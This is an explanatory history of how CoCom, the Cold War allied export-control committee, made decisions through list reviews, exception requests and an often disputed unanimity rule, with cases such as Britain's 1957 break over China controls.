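# How CoCom made decisions: unanimity, exceptions and United States influence

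## What CoCom was and what it controlled

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was an informal committee of allied governments that met in Paris from 1950 to 1994. The United States, most of the other NATO countries, Japan and eventually Australia used it to agree on goods and technologies that their companies should not sell to communist countries. The controls covered weapons and nuclear materials, but most of the committee's work concerned *dual-use items*, products and technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment. Decisions required unanimity, so any member could veto a proposal.

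### Members and targets

The United States began restricting its exports to the Soviet bloc in 1948 and spent the next year asking Western European governments to do the same, at first one by one. According to *The Consultative Group* (1955), a US Commerce Department staff study, Britain and France drew up a joint list in early 1949, based on the American one but much shorter. By the middle of that year it was clear that the governments needed to negotiate as a group, and in October six of them met in Paris: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium. The study dates CoCom's first meeting to February 1950. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment (1979), says CoCom began operating on 1 January of that year.

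Luxembourg, Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany were taking part before the end of 1950. Portugal followed in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain and Australia joined much later, bringing the total to seventeen. Iceland was the only NATO country that stayed out. The European neutrals also stayed out. Of these, Sweden and Switzerland mattered a good deal because their firms could supply some of the products on CoCom's lists. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, both cooperated informally and somewhat unpredictably.

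Members called the countries targeted by the controls *proscribed countries*. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (Raanan, 1991), a law journal study written near the end of CoCom's existence, lists twelve: the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria, Albania, Mongolia, China, North Korea, Vietnam and Cambodia. East Germany is not listed because it had united with West Germany a few months earlier. The United States wanted Cuba proscribed too, but it never was.

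CoCom changed its treatment of China more than its treatment of any other country. During the Korean War, the members set up a separate China Committee and applied harsher restrictions to China than to the Soviet Union, a gap that lasted until 1957. From 1981, they let China buy more advanced technology than the Soviet Union could. The killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 ended further relaxation.

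### Why governments wanted common controls

If the US government stops an American firm from selling a machine tool and a West German firm offers a similar one, the buyer still gets the tool and the American firm loses the order. Officials use the term *foreign availability* when a comparable product is available from a supplier outside the controls. Casey (2023), in the Congressional Research Service report *Export Controls—International Coordination*, gives two standing reasons for coordinating controls: coordination makes them more effective, and it lowers their cost to the country that imposes them. Common rules also help prevent resale, where a buyer in a friendly country passes the goods on.

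CoCom also gave the Western Europeans some reassurance. Casey draws on the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, whose history of CoCom argues that each government learned through the committee what all the others were willing to embargo. A government could then judge whether giving up the trade was worth it, with less fear that a neighbour was quietly taking the orders.

The military case for controlling civilian technology came from NATO's strategy. The alliance could not match the Warsaw Pact in troops and conventional weapons, and in December 1952 its council chose to put the quality of its forces ahead of their quantity. Wallerstein and Snyder, in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, argue that this choice committed the West to denying technology to the other side, since better weapons are an advantage only while the opponent cannot build them too. The same reasoning applies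 to the computers and machine tools used to design and make weapons, but the members never settled how far it should extend. In 1955 the US Commerce Department was already complaining that the other members accepted controls on goods of direct military importance but generally not on goods that merely supported the industry behind the Soviet military.

### An agreement without a treaty

CoCom had no charter. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, a short unclassified summary from the early 1980s, describes it as a "gentleman's agreement" with no standing under international law. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted whether the founders had ever written down their understanding. CoCom's rules built up over time as interpretive notes, administrative principles and habit. Raanan reports that members recorded procedural agreements as footnotes to the control lists.

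The members also said little about CoCom in public. The US government disclosed its existence only in 1953, in reply to complaints in Congress that the allies were not doing their share. Even in 1988 the committee rarely announced its decisions or even its meetings, as the Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls* noted after a two-day session that closed without a statement. The reasons were largely domestic. Several European governments doubted the legality of a peacetime embargo, and some faced critics at home who would have attacked them for joining an American one. When the United States tried in the 1980s to base CoCom on a treaty, Western European delegates answered that their parliaments would not approve it.

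CoCom's members never published the common lists, but each had to tell its own exporters what they could not sell, and some printed national lists that were nearly identical to the common ones. The American list marked the items that only the United States controlled, so anyone who crossed those out had a fairly accurate copy of CoCom's industrial list.

CoCom's permanent organisation was tiny. Raanan gives it a secretariat of thirty and a budget of $500,000, and Browning (1988), in *U.S. Seeks Support for Strengthening Of Export Controls at Cocom Meeting*, places its staff in an annex of the US Embassy in Paris. Much of the work was done elsewhere, and a British minister told Parliament in 1985 that staff in Paris, London and the other members' capitals shared it (Hansard, 1985).

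CoCom could stay small because it issued no export licences, which are government permissions to ship particular goods abroad. Each member issued licences under its own law. When the members agreed to control an item, each government had to write it into its national regulations. Only those regulations bound companies, and CoCom had no power to punish anyone. In Britain, for instance, a 1989 order listed the controlled goods in a long schedule, and an exporter who broke the order risked a fine of up to £2,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

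### The three lists

CoCom kept three lists. The munitions list covered military items, the atomic energy list covered fissionable materials, reactors and their components, and the industrial list, usually called the International List, covered dual-use items that did not belong on the other two. Members seldom argued over the first two, since nobody seriously proposed selling missiles to the Soviet Union. Nearly all the disputes were about the International List, which in 1979 had ten groups, including metalworking machinery, chemical equipment, electronics, metals, petroleum products and rubber.

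Only some of the items on the International List were under embargo. The list had three grades, which the Office of Technology Assessment described as they stood in 1979. The grades were much older than that, and the Commerce Department counted the items in each before and after a large revision in August 1954.

| Grade | What a member could allow | Items before August 1954 | Items after |
|---|---|---|---|
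| List I: embargoed | No sale, unless the other members agreed to an exception | about 260 | about 170 |
| List II: limited by quantity | Sales up to a set number or value; anything more needed an exception | about 90 | about 20 |
| List III: watched | Sales, provided the government kept track of how the buyer used the goods and reported to CoCom | about 100 | about 60 |

List I held most of the items that caused trouble and is the only grade mentioned in the CIA summary, so the lower two may not have mattered much by the 1980s.

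The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, at the height of the Korean War, and had shrunk to 149 by March 1976. These counts are outside estimates, pieced together from national lists and private interviews. They are a rough guide to how strict the controls were, because an "item" was a technical description that might cover one machine or a whole class of them. By the late 1970s, according to the US government, a typical review added and deleted only a few items and mostly updated the descriptions. Such updates could loosen or tighten the controls without changing the number of items.

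### Two kinds of decision

The members decided which items belonged on the lists and whether a particular sale of a listed item could go ahead anyway. Much of what people later said about CoCom is hard to follow without separating these two kinds of decision.

CoCom's members revised the embargo list in a *list review*, held every three or four years. For the 1979 review, governments submitted proposals to add or delete items at least four months beforehand, and any member could respond with a counterproposal. Two rounds of bargaining followed, and an agreed list took effect after sixty days. According to the CIA summary, items were judged by how well the Soviet Union could already make them and what military use they might have. A review that began in February 1958 ended in July with what a British minister, in Hansard (1958), called "a substantial relaxation of the Embargo List". The estimated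 number of embargoed items fell from 181 to 118. Britain planned to publish its new list on 15 August, effective the same day.

The second sort began with an *exception request*, in which one government asked the others to allow a single sale to a proscribed country. Delegates in Paris considered these requests every week. Approving one did not change the list, so the next firm with the same product needed a new request.

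### One sale from start to finish

Suppose that in 1978 a French company wants to sell a computer to a steelworks in China. It applies to the French government for an export licence. It never has any contact with CoCom, because the committee did not deal with exporters.

French officials compare the machine's specifications with the International List. If the computer is not advanced enough to be listed, CoCom is not involved. If it is one of the less advanced models on the list, France may be able to license the sale itself and report it to the other members afterwards, which is called an *administrative exception*. This computer is more powerful than those models. The officials can refuse the application themselves, since governments forwarded only those they chose to support, or they can send an exception request to CoCom in Paris.

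When a member government asked CoCom to approve the sale of a computer to China, the other delegations passed the request to their capitals. Officials there looked at what the computer could do, who would use it and for what, and whether China could buy something similar from a country outside CoCom. In Washington, the State Department received the papers and consulted the Departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, with the CIA advising. Other governments had their own procedures for reviewing requests.

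The answers come back to the weekly meeting. A delegation can approve the sale, approve part of it or object. It can also *reserve*, which means withholding its opinion and so postponing the decision. If everyone approves, CoCom informs France, and the French government issues a licence under French law. If any member objects, there is no agreement, and France can either give up the sale or declare a *national-interest exception* and go ahead, which governments very rarely did.

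If the computer contains American parts, the company also needs a *re-export licence* from the United States, whatever the committee in Paris has decided.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom's members cut the industrial list sharply in June 1990 and agreed on a new, shorter one in May 1991. After the Soviet Union broke up, many members came to see CoCom as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy. In November 1993 the members agreed to close it, and it ended on 31 March 1994.

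They had no replacement ready and kept using CoCom's lists in the meantime, under what was called *national discretion*. As Grimmett (2006) explains in *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*, this meant that each country decided for itself what to export, and none could veto another's decision.

National discretion, intended as a stopgap, became the permanent rule in July 1996, when 33 states approved the Wassenaar Arrangement. They included Russia, Poland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria. Its founding text, *Initial Elements* (1996), states that the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states and makes each decision to allow or refuse a transfer the "sole responsibility" of the government concerned.

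The controlled goods changed much less than the procedure between CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement. The House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC* reports a US Commerce Department official as saying that the core Wassenaar list was not very different from CoCom's list of 1993. Members still made collective decisions, such as changes to the lists, by consensus, but they no longer reviewed individual sales in advance, which had been the other half of CoCom's work.

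If the French company had applied again in 1997 to sell a listed computer to the same steelworks, only the French government would have reviewed the application. France could have approved the sale even if Germany had refused an essentially identical one within the previous three years, but it would have had to notify the other members within sixty days of approval.

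## What the unanimity rule meant and whom it favoured

CoCom's members agreed that the committee decided by unanimity, but they disagreed about what followed when members did not all agree. For example, if Britain wanted to sell a machine tool to Poland and the United States objected, Britain would not have the committee's approval. Diplomats and later writers have given three different answers to whether Britain would then have to refuse its exporter a licence.

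If unanimity gave each member a binding veto, Britain had to refuse. *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, a commentary from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, comes close to this reading. It describes each member as having a "de facto veto power", which the United States used most often.

Unanimity could instead mean that all members had to agree before CoCom could make a common recommendation. The American objection then meant only that the allies had no shared advice to give, and Britain decided for itself. A State Department official similarly told a House subcommittee in March 1976 that actions in CoCom were "in effect, recommendations to member governments" and took effect only through each member's own laws. The testimony appears in *Export Controls* (1979), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

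Unanimity may instead have been a custom. Everyone knew Britain was free to go ahead with a sale, but it would hardly ever do so, because its allies would resent the sale and might stop respecting British objections in return. The same official seems also to have had this in mind, telling the subcommittee that CoCom held together because its members recognised that there would be no common policy unless they followed its decisions.

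According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous because none of them was legally binding. A majority vote is useful where the losing side has to comply. If CoCom had adopted a control by fourteen votes to one, fourteen countries would have applied it and the buyer would have gone to the fifteenth.

The three readings imply different behaviour by governments. Under a binding veto, no sale would have followed an objection. If the committee only gave advice, governments would have gone ahead fairly often, whenever they thought an objection mistaken. If unanimity was a custom, they would have gone ahead rarely and faced some political consequences when they did.

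### The argument of January 1959

The members argued the point on 12 January 1959, while rewriting the general principles of the exceptions procedure. The minutes, CoCom's *Record of Discussion on the Revision of the Strategic Export Controls* (1959), give each delegation's position. Belgium, Britain and the United States had each submitted a draft. The British draft would have let a government authorise an export on its own judgement after taking full account of the committee's views, while the American draft required the committee's unanimous agreement.

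The three delegations could not reconcile the two, so they wrote a joint text that left the question out. The US delegate explained that the existing procedure did not mention it either, and that their job was only to revise that procedure. The joint text allowed an exception "after full consideration by the Committee", and only if refusing the sale would threaten the exporting country's economic, political or social well-being seriously enough to override the security concerns.

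Britain accepted this but put on record its interpretation that the decision whether to export rested, "as in the past, exclusively with the exporting country". The Italian delegate agreed, and the Japanese delegate said that this had always been Japan's understanding. The Danish delegate thought the new wording was less clear than the old and said that, if the members adopted it, Denmark would want to join the British statement. The old procedure had dealt only with matters a government could judge for itself, whereas the new one weighed them against security, on which the committee was the competent judge. The French delegate referred the British statement to the French government.

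The US delegate did not deny that every country had a sovereign right to make the final decision. But he said that unanimity had been fundamental to the committee's work, that breaches of it could seriously endanger the controls, and that the United States would expect any breach to be "exceptional indeed". The German delegate said that the final decision lay with the exporting government, as it always had, but that this government would fully consider the others' objections and there would be "practically no departure from the unwritten rule of unanimity".

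Nobody at the meeting claimed that an objection bound the exporting government, not even the delegation that had wanted unanimity written into the text. The United States was asking for restraint, but the minutes do not show how much the other governments intended to exercise. A government loses nothing by reserving a right in front of its allies, even if it never plans to use it, but Britain had used this one less than two years earlier.

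### Britain's break over China in 1957

Controls on China were harsher than those on the Soviet Union, a gap officials called the *China differential*. Britain wanted to end it. F. M. Bennett, a member of Parliament, told the government on 20 May 1957 that people on both sides of the House found it ludicrous to treat the two communist powers differently. The minister replied that Britain would attend a meeting of CoCom's China Committee that week and would "have to reconsider the whole position" if the meeting brought no agreement (Hansard, 1957).

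On 27 May the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the Commons that Britain was making a further effort in the committee that day, according to Hansard. On 30 May he announced that Britain would from then on use the same lists for China as for the Soviet bloc. Items embargoed for both would stay embargoed. The rest would move to the lists for limited or watched goods, or become free to sell.

Lloyd's statement, also in Hansard, presented this as a change within the system. Britain would go on cooperating with its allies in controlling trade with both the Soviet bloc and China. Where the Soviet list limited the quantity of an item, Britain would issue no licences for China until the members had discussed the size of the quotas in Paris. The opposition complained that Britain had already waited too long. Kenneth Younger said the discussions had lasted "three years and more", and that such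 rigidity made nonsense of consultation. Asked whether the other countries would follow, Lloyd said he expected most of them to.

GAO's account, which mentions neither Britain nor China, reports that the other members concurred because they believed they had no alternative. The United States was still giving its allies significant aid at the time, and American law allowed it to cut off aid to governments that did not apply similar controls, though it never did so.

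The disagreement did Britain very little harm. Around the middle of June the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote in *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* that he was happy it had not stirred up much trouble in Congress or the press, and thanked Eisenhower for helping to keep things quiet. Macmillan had reason to play down the dispute, but other evidence also suggests that it did little damage. Eisenhower had told a news conference on 5 June that there did not seem to be much advantage in keeping the differential. Three days later he invited the Queen to visit the United States that October.

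This is hard to reconcile with a binding veto, but Britain did not treat the committee's view as mere advice either. It negotiated for years, gave public warning, made another attempt three days before the break, and then changed only the part of the controls that it could not defend at home. That looks more like a government breaking a custom while trying to limit the damage. The break did Britain little harm, partly because most other members wanted the same thing and the American president half agreed with them. A government acting alone for one contract could not count on either.

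### National-interest exceptions and the Harrier

According to a State Department official whom *Multilateral Export Control Policy* describes as well informed, governments used national-interest exceptions to go ahead with sales despite an objection about 12 times in 30 years. In 1977 alone, the members turned down 31 requests, so governments must have accepted the great majority of refusals.

This suggests that following the committee's decisions was a custom. If governments had regarded them as advice, they would surely have ignored them more than once every few years. But the figure is one official's estimate of what happened in a secretive organisation, and it leaves out the sales that governments never brought to the committee. According to the same study, it was far more common for a difficult case to stay out of CoCom altogether, either because a government saw no need to submit it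 or because it preferred to deal with its allies directly at the highest political level.

Britain's plan to sell Harrier combat jets to China is the study's example of the direct route. If Britain had asked for an exception in the ordinary way, any other member could have objected at a weekly meeting of mid-level diplomats. Britain instead took the proposal directly to the other governments, but it still had to persuade its allies. French officials criticised British eagerness for the sale and considered the distinction between "defensive" and offensive aircraft academic. Britain still hoped to sell Harriers to China in 1984.

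The Harrier case suggests that the custom was broader than CoCom's own procedure. Britain could avoid a formal refusal in Paris, and the embarrassment of defying one, but it still consulted the governments whose objections mattered. The case also means that counting only open breaches makes CoCom look more orderly than it was.

Members expected each other to show restraint both in selling against everyone else's advice and in blocking sales that everyone else would allow. In late 1977 the United States took the position that no one member could impose its view against the others' shared view without putting CoCom's survival in doubt. GAO noted that the United States nevertheless kept trying to impose its own approach, and that US officials thought of their government as "the conscience of COCOM".

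### Why the starting point mattered

Governments respected an objection most of the time, even if only by custom. An objection preserved the status quo, so which members gained depended on what the status quo was.

| Decision | Result if one member objects | Members who gain |
|---|---|---|
| Add an item to the list | Firms can go on selling it | Those who want looser controls |
| Remove an item or raise a limit | The item stays under control | Those who want tighter controls |
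| Allow one sale of an embargoed item | The sale has no CoCom approval | Those who want tighter controls |

In a list decision, for example, three members might be setting a speed limit for computers, below which firms may sell any machine freely. The strictest member wants a limit of 10 units, the middle one 20 and the most lenient 30. Each likes a limit less the further it is from the one it prefers.

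If the limit starts at 10, the strictest member already has what it wants and blocks any increase, even though the other two would both prefer 20. If it starts at 30, the most lenient member blocks any reduction. The same three governments, with the same preferences and voting rule, end up with limits that differ by a factor of three. Any starting limit between 10 and 30 also stays in place, because any change would move it further from what at least one member wants. Under majority rule, they could move to 20 from either end, since two of the three would vote for it.

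The starting point also matters because computers get faster. Suppose every machine doubles in speed and each member doubles its preferred limit, to 20, 40 and 60. A limit of 30, which the most lenient member used to prefer, is now half of what that member wants. The strictest member can block an increase, so the control becomes tighter even though the limit has not changed. A limit of 10 would now be too low for all three members. They could agree to raise it, but the strictest would not accept anything above 30, which is as far above its preferred 20 as 10 is below it.

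CoCom's initial embargo list came mainly from the US list, when the allies depended on American aid, and GAO concluded that unanimity therefore "insured U.S. veto power over any dilution of controls". However, the members diluted the controls a great deal in 1954 and again in 1958, although the United States could have blocked the cuts both times.

The likely explanation is that a veto gives a member less power when another member can ignore the agreed limit. Suppose that the limit is 10 and the most lenient member threatens to sell machines at 30 anyway. If it does, buyers can get machines of that speed, and the effective limit becomes 30. The strictest member would do better to agree to 20. Britain's warning in May 1957 was a threat of this kind, and Britain carried it out a year before the 1958 cut. *Trade as a strategic weapon* (Mastanduno, 1988) also describes a tacit exchange over the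 1954 cut, in which American officials accepted shorter lists and persuaded the other members to enforce them better.

A strict member could also act alone, but with less effect than a lenient one. It could not create a common control by itself, whereas a single lenient government could undo one for everybody. In 1979 the United States controlled 38 categories of industrial goods that CoCom did not, but buyers could often get such goods elsewhere.

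In the late 1960s, CoCom members blocked each other's attempts both to tighten and to loosen controls on computers. According to Gong's *Computers for China* (2025), which draws on archives in several countries, the US delegation argued in October 1968 that no computer covered by CoCom's definition should go to China. The next month Britain proposed looser controls on computers not meant for space exploration or weapons, and the United States objected that communist countries might use them to develop nuclear weapons and missiles. In January 1969 British officials told the State Department that they would accept tighter restrictions on component technology and production equipment but were "not in the mood" to curtail sales of finished computers.

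In 1969 the members agreed on a new China differential. They simplified licensing for sales to the Soviet Union but excluded 42 items when the buyer was China. Unlike in 1957, no member had to defy the others to end the differential, because the United States, the strictest member, changed its position. President Nixon lifted the general US embargo on China in 1971, and by March 1975 the members had agreed to remove 41 of the 42 items, leaving only computers.

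CoCom refused the sale of an embargoed item by default, and a single objection was enough to block an exception. From 1953 until Spain joined in the 1980s, CoCom had fifteen members, so each request needed the agreement of fourteen other governments. If each government objected to 5% of requests, independently of the rest, the chance that none objected would be 0.95^14, or about 49%, and about 51% of requests would fail. If it took two objections to stop a sale, only about 15% would fail.

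CoCom's members refused only about 3% of exception requests in 1977. If each of the fifteen had objected to one request in twenty at random, the unanimity rule would have blocked more than half, so the custom of restraint had to cover objections too. Governments were evidently more selective than this. They also had some idea of what the others would accept, and could drop hopeless applications before they reached Paris.

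### How list reviews ran

Much of the list survived the 1978–79 review without any member defending it. Proposals were due by 2 June 1978, and negotiations were to run from October until the following August. Once a draft was under discussion, a member that wanted to revise an item needed at least one other country to agree.

The industrial list then had 105 categories. The governments made initial proposals to change 82 of them. Under the rules, members could not discuss the other 23, so those stayed as they were for another few years without any government having to cast a veto.

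The United States made initial proposals on 39 categories and counterproposals on another 20. It also wanted to add 16 new items, and proposed to free only three existing categories completely. Most of its other proposals tightened, relaxed or clarified parts of the existing controls.

GAO followed several items through the American bureaucracy and found that in some cases a control was kept only because officials had run out of time. On 2 May 1978, an American technical group reported that one item had limited uses, that some communist countries could already make it, and that it should come off the list. An official drafted a proposal ten days later, but the State Department did not have time to review and complete it before the deadline, so it never went to Paris. No other country had proposed a change, and the item was likely to remain under control despite the group's recommendation.

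Disagreement between departments had the same effect. Technical experts recommended freeing another item because intelligence reports indicated that the Soviet Union already had it. The Defense Department first opposed this and then dropped its objection, but the departments could not agree about the item's military uses, and the United States made no proposal. It eventually submitted a counterproposal objecting to parts of another government's plan to ease the control. An official wrote that June that the agencies had fully agreed on only one of the US proposals. A US proposal to remove an item therefore had to get through negotiations in Washington before the fourteen other governments considered it.

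The next major review was more openly hostile. *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*, a Wall Street Journal report by Kempe and Lachica (1984), described angry negotiations over about 100 American requests, most of which would have strengthened the embargo. One dispute was over robotics, which CoCom had never controlled. The Western Europeans doubted that it made sense to start when the technology was already fairly widespread. The United States also feared that the Soviet military would use networkable personal computers for command and control, but British and Japanese delegates answered that Moscow could buy them in shops in Singapore, Hong Kong, Sweden or Austria.

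The Americans also wanted to control advanced diesel engines. They argued that weak engines had hampered Soviet tanks and submarines, and that the Soviet Union should not be able to buy better ones from West Germany. A German trade expert thought German businesses saw this as "overzealousness".

American negotiators tended to open with demands they did not expect to win and then trade them down. This made some sense because any member could refuse an addition outright, and a long list of requests gave the Americans something to give up. But William Root, a former State Department official who had resigned in 1983 partly over US export control strategy, said it damaged US credibility and weakened discipline among members, whose willing compliance was essential to a nonbinding agreement. Other delegations had their own tactics. A US Senate aide who had visited CoCom complained of endless haggling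 over the meaning of words. Haggling served members who were content with the current list nearly as well as a veto, and it attracted less blame.

By July 1984 the United States had won some of what it asked for. The members had added electronics-grade silicon, printed circuit boards, large floating dry docks, some robotics technology, spacecraft and ceramics used to make semiconductors. The United States had withdrawn many other requests.

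Computers were already on the list, so here Japan and the Western Europeans were asking for change. CoCom had not set new computer standards since 1976. After several years of negotiation, the members freed most simple 8-bit personal computers and raised the threshold for mainframes, the largest commercial machines, from 32 to 48 million bits of data a second. The most advanced 32-bit personal computers remained under embargo. The same settlement introduced CoCom's first rules on software, which restricted more sophisticated programs with possible military uses but left ordinary shop products free. The United States accepted faster computers and the others accepted controls on software, although either side could have vetoed the change it disliked.

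Eight years was too long to wait for new computer standards. In February 1985 the members decided to stop reviewing everything at once. A British minister explained that they would divide the lists into four segments and review each one every four years (Hansard, 1985). This spread out the work, but members could still fail to agree on changes when a segment came up for review.

### The 1987 proposals on removal and expiry

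The strongest criticism of the rule came from *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, published in 1987 by a panel of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science. The panel called unanimity "an unnecessary obstacle" to removing an item, but thought it essential for adding one, because every member has to be convinced that a new control is wise.

The panel's argument was mainly about enforcement. If fourteen governments concluded that a control was pointless but one insisted on keeping it, the item would stay on the list and the fourteen would still have to issue the licences and inspect the shipments. The panel expected them to pay lip service to the control and perhaps to undermine it by enforcing it laxly. The embargo that the objecting government had preserved would then have very little practical effect. Other controls could also suffer,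 because officials and companies that saw some items on the list as absurd would have less reason to take the rest seriously. Officials in Europe and Asia had told the panel that the list far exceeded what CoCom could control.

The panel therefore recommended a way for members to remove items without unanimous agreement. It also suggested a "sunset" provision, under which certain items would drop off the list automatically at the next regular review unless the members justified them again and agreed to keep them. Governments that wanted to keep such an item, rather than those that wanted to remove it, would then need everyone's consent.

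Members could still renew an expiring control that they all thought useful. In the earlier example, three governments prefer speed limits of 10, 20 and 30. If the fastest computer on the market runs at 60 and the old limit lapses, the effective limit becomes 60. All three would prefer any limit between 10 and 30, so they have a reason to reach a deal. The most lenient member would have the strongest bargaining position, because a lapse would hurt it least. An item would drop off the list only if at least one member saw no point in controlling it, or if the negotiations failed. Under an expiry rule, someone would also have had to make a case for keeping each of the 23 categories that nobody had proposed to change in 1978.

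The panel cautiously suggested that expiry might apply only to the less advanced items that members could already license themselves as administrative exceptions. It also wanted to shorten the review cycle from four years to perhaps two, because countries outside CoCom were quickly learning to make the same products. It recognised that more frequent reviews would probably require a shorter list.

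There is still a case for keeping the veto on removals. If additions need unanimity and removals do not, items are much easier to take off the list than to put back. In the computer example, two members could raise the limit from 10 to 20, and any member that preferred 20 could then block a return to 10, even if the change proved a mistake. Relisting an item also cannot undo some mistakes, since the buyer already has the machines and may know how to make them.

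Commercial pressure is another reason for caution. The National Academies themselves observed that many members put less effort than the United States into working out what to control, mostly reacted to American proposals, and often did so under pressure from their own industries. A majority for removing an item might then reflect how many countries had a manufacturer looking for orders. The United States would also lose bargaining power. In 1954 it obtained better enforcement in return for agreeing to shorter lists, which it could not have done if the others had been able to remove items without its consent. If the others had outvoted it on something it considered vital, it might have relied more heavily on its own controls over American parts and technology abroad, which the Academies' panel regarded as a serious irritant among allies.

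The strength of this case depends on who else can supply the item. The veto preserves an effective control if only CoCom countries make the item and most of them still enforce the control. If firms in Singapore or Sweden sell the same product freely, the veto keeps the item on the list but does little to restrict its supply. The panel came close to this distinction when it said that CoCom could probably control effectively only technologies that few friendly countries outside the group could produce for themselves. A rule that required unanimity to remove scarce technologies from the list but allowed a large majority to remove widely available ones would have answered much of the panel's criticism. However, the members would have had to agree on what counted as widely available, and in the 1978 review US government departments had not managed to agree on a standard even among themselves.

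## How the exceptions procedure worked

Members could agree to an exception more easily than to removing an item from the list, because an exception covered a single sale and left the item on the list. A government might object to letting the Soviet military buy a certain computer freely but see little danger in the sale of one machine to a known factory.

Members also had quicker procedures for sales that seemed less risky, although these changed over the years.

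| Route | What it covered | Part played by the other members |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the list | Every later sale of the item | All had to agree in a list review |
| Full exception | One sale of an embargoed item | Reviewed the sale beforehand, and any of them could object |
| Favourable consideration | Some listed items, on certain conditions | Reviewed the sale beforehand, probably expecting to approve it |
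| Minimum shipment | One small sale of no security consequence | Could object within a time limit, under the 1959 rules |
| Administrative exception | Less advanced listed items | Received a report afterwards |

The 1987 National Academies panel placed sales eligible for *favourable consideration* between those a government could license at its own discretion and those that needed full CoCom approval, but it did not define the term. The name suggests that members would normally approve such a sale if it met conditions they had already agreed on.

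According to GAO, administrative exceptions amounted to about $100 million a year in the late 1970s, compared with about $200 million for full exceptions. Governments also only had to notify CoCom of spare parts and servicing, equipment sent abroad temporarily for demonstrations, and items of small value. The other members could not object to any of these sales in advance, and the reports often arrived very late.

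### The tests written in 1959

The members rewrote the rules for exceptions in 1959, after the large cuts to the embargo list in 1958. According to the American delegate in CoCom's January minutes, a large shipment had until then needed a *quid pro quo*, an important benefit in return. The joint text drafted that month replaced this requirement with a test of serious damage to the exporting country's economic, political or social well-being.

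Few sales could meet this test. Italy had asked for it to include the word "social", and the United States agreed on the understanding that this meant labour unrest serious enough to threaten political or economic stability. The Italian delegate still worried that purely local difficulties would not qualify, since they could hardly count as damage to a whole country. The American delegate replied that this would depend largely on how serious they were. The French delegate found the wording very severe. The German delegate expected it to make exceptions extremely difficult to obtain and thought this was right, but wanted members to be more flexible about smaller sales in return.

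A separate procedure for *minimum shipments* already let members approve negligible sales. The American delegate called it an "escape valve" that protected the controls from criticism. But a machine worth $25,000 or $30,000, with slight strategic importance, fitted neither procedure, because it was too expensive to be negligible and no government could plausibly claim that losing the order would endanger the country.

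The German delegate wanted members to judge such cases on their merits, and the French delegate suggested adding the word "medium" to "minimum". The Danish delegate saw no justification for a middle category so soon after members had cut the list heavily. The Japanese delegate thought the procedure had always been for goods that were both low in value and of minor strategic importance. The United States proposed a test based on quantity instead of value, which would also require the sale to be "of no consequence from the security point of view".

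By July the members had approved a full draft of the exceptions procedure, except for the paragraph on small shipments, according to CoCom's *Record of Discussion on the Review of the Strategic Export Controls* (1959). The serious-damage test probably survived in some form, though its wording may have changed since January. Britain proposed letting a government use the small-shipments procedure even for sales of more than minimal value or quantity, if the government itself was satisfied that they had no security consequence. The American delegate objected that the government would no longer have to demonstrate this to the committee. The chairman put the British sentence into a compromise text. The American delegate accepted it subject to approval from Washington, and every other delegation accepted it. The compromise gave France and Germany most of what they had wanted for medium-sized sales.

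The British draft also required governments to consult the committee before licensing any shipment of embargoed goods above a certain value. The limit was very low, probably $150, but the figure is garbled in the digitised copies of both the draft and a later French memorandum. Members also had to consider the cumulative effect of exceptions, since many small shipments could add up to a large one.

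The French memorandum, CoCom's *Procedure for Minimum Shipments* (1959), describes the final rules for small shipments above the limit. The exporting government could go ahead without express approval if no member objected within 18 calendar days. By contrast, a member that did not reply held up an ordinary request.

The French delegation complained that this left the committee with no record of its position on sales it had never discussed. The members agreed that the secretariat would list these sales in a monthly document, according to CoCom's *Record of Discussion on the Procedure for Recording Minimum Shipments Cases* (1959). Governments were already including their minimum-shipment licences in monthly statistical returns, a practice the members had confirmed in March in CoCom's *Record of Discussion on the Statistical Reporting Procedure for Minimum Shipments* (1959).

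Governments wanted the exceptions procedure because it let them accept a strict reading of the list without completely closing off trade. One example is a dispute about electronic valves, the glass tubes used in radios and radar before transistors replaced them. In June 1959 the British delegate agreed with the Netherlands that a type called the E88CC fell within the list's definition. CoCom's *Record of Statement by the United Kingdom Delegate* (1959) reports that Britain had refused an application to export this valve and would keep refusing, except perhaps for small quantities under the exceptions procedures.

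### A request in the 1970s

In 1973 the members negotiated a timetable for exception requests. Suppose again that in 1978 France has asked the other members to approve a computer for a Chinese steelworks.

In Washington, officials from several departments first discussed an exception request in a working group. If they disagreed, the request could go up to deputy assistant secretaries and then to a committee of assistant secretaries. The State Department spoke for the United States in CoCom, but it could not recommend approval until the Defense Department and the other agencies involved agreed. Most of the other delegates in Paris had the authority to decide on exception requests themselves.

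The committee is due to decide 18 days after France submits the request. If a member is not ready and reserves its opinion, the request automatically comes up again two weeks later, on day 32. Each further extension lasts a week and requires France's agreement.

France can refuse an extension to avoid endless delay, but it has little reason to, because a government forced to answer at once can simply object, leaving France with a refusal instead of a delay. The timetable therefore depended on the reviewing governments' willingness to meet the deadlines, which the United States missed more often than any other member.

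France can also withdraw the request, perhaps because the buyer has lost patience or an objection seems certain. Members willing to approve the sale can attach conditions.

### Conditions and weaker products

The National Academies described two common kinds of condition. The members could restrict who used the equipment and for what, or require the exporter to supply a less capable model. In the French case, they might approve the export only if the steelworks used the computer to control its furnaces, or only if the exporter replaced the processor with a slower one.

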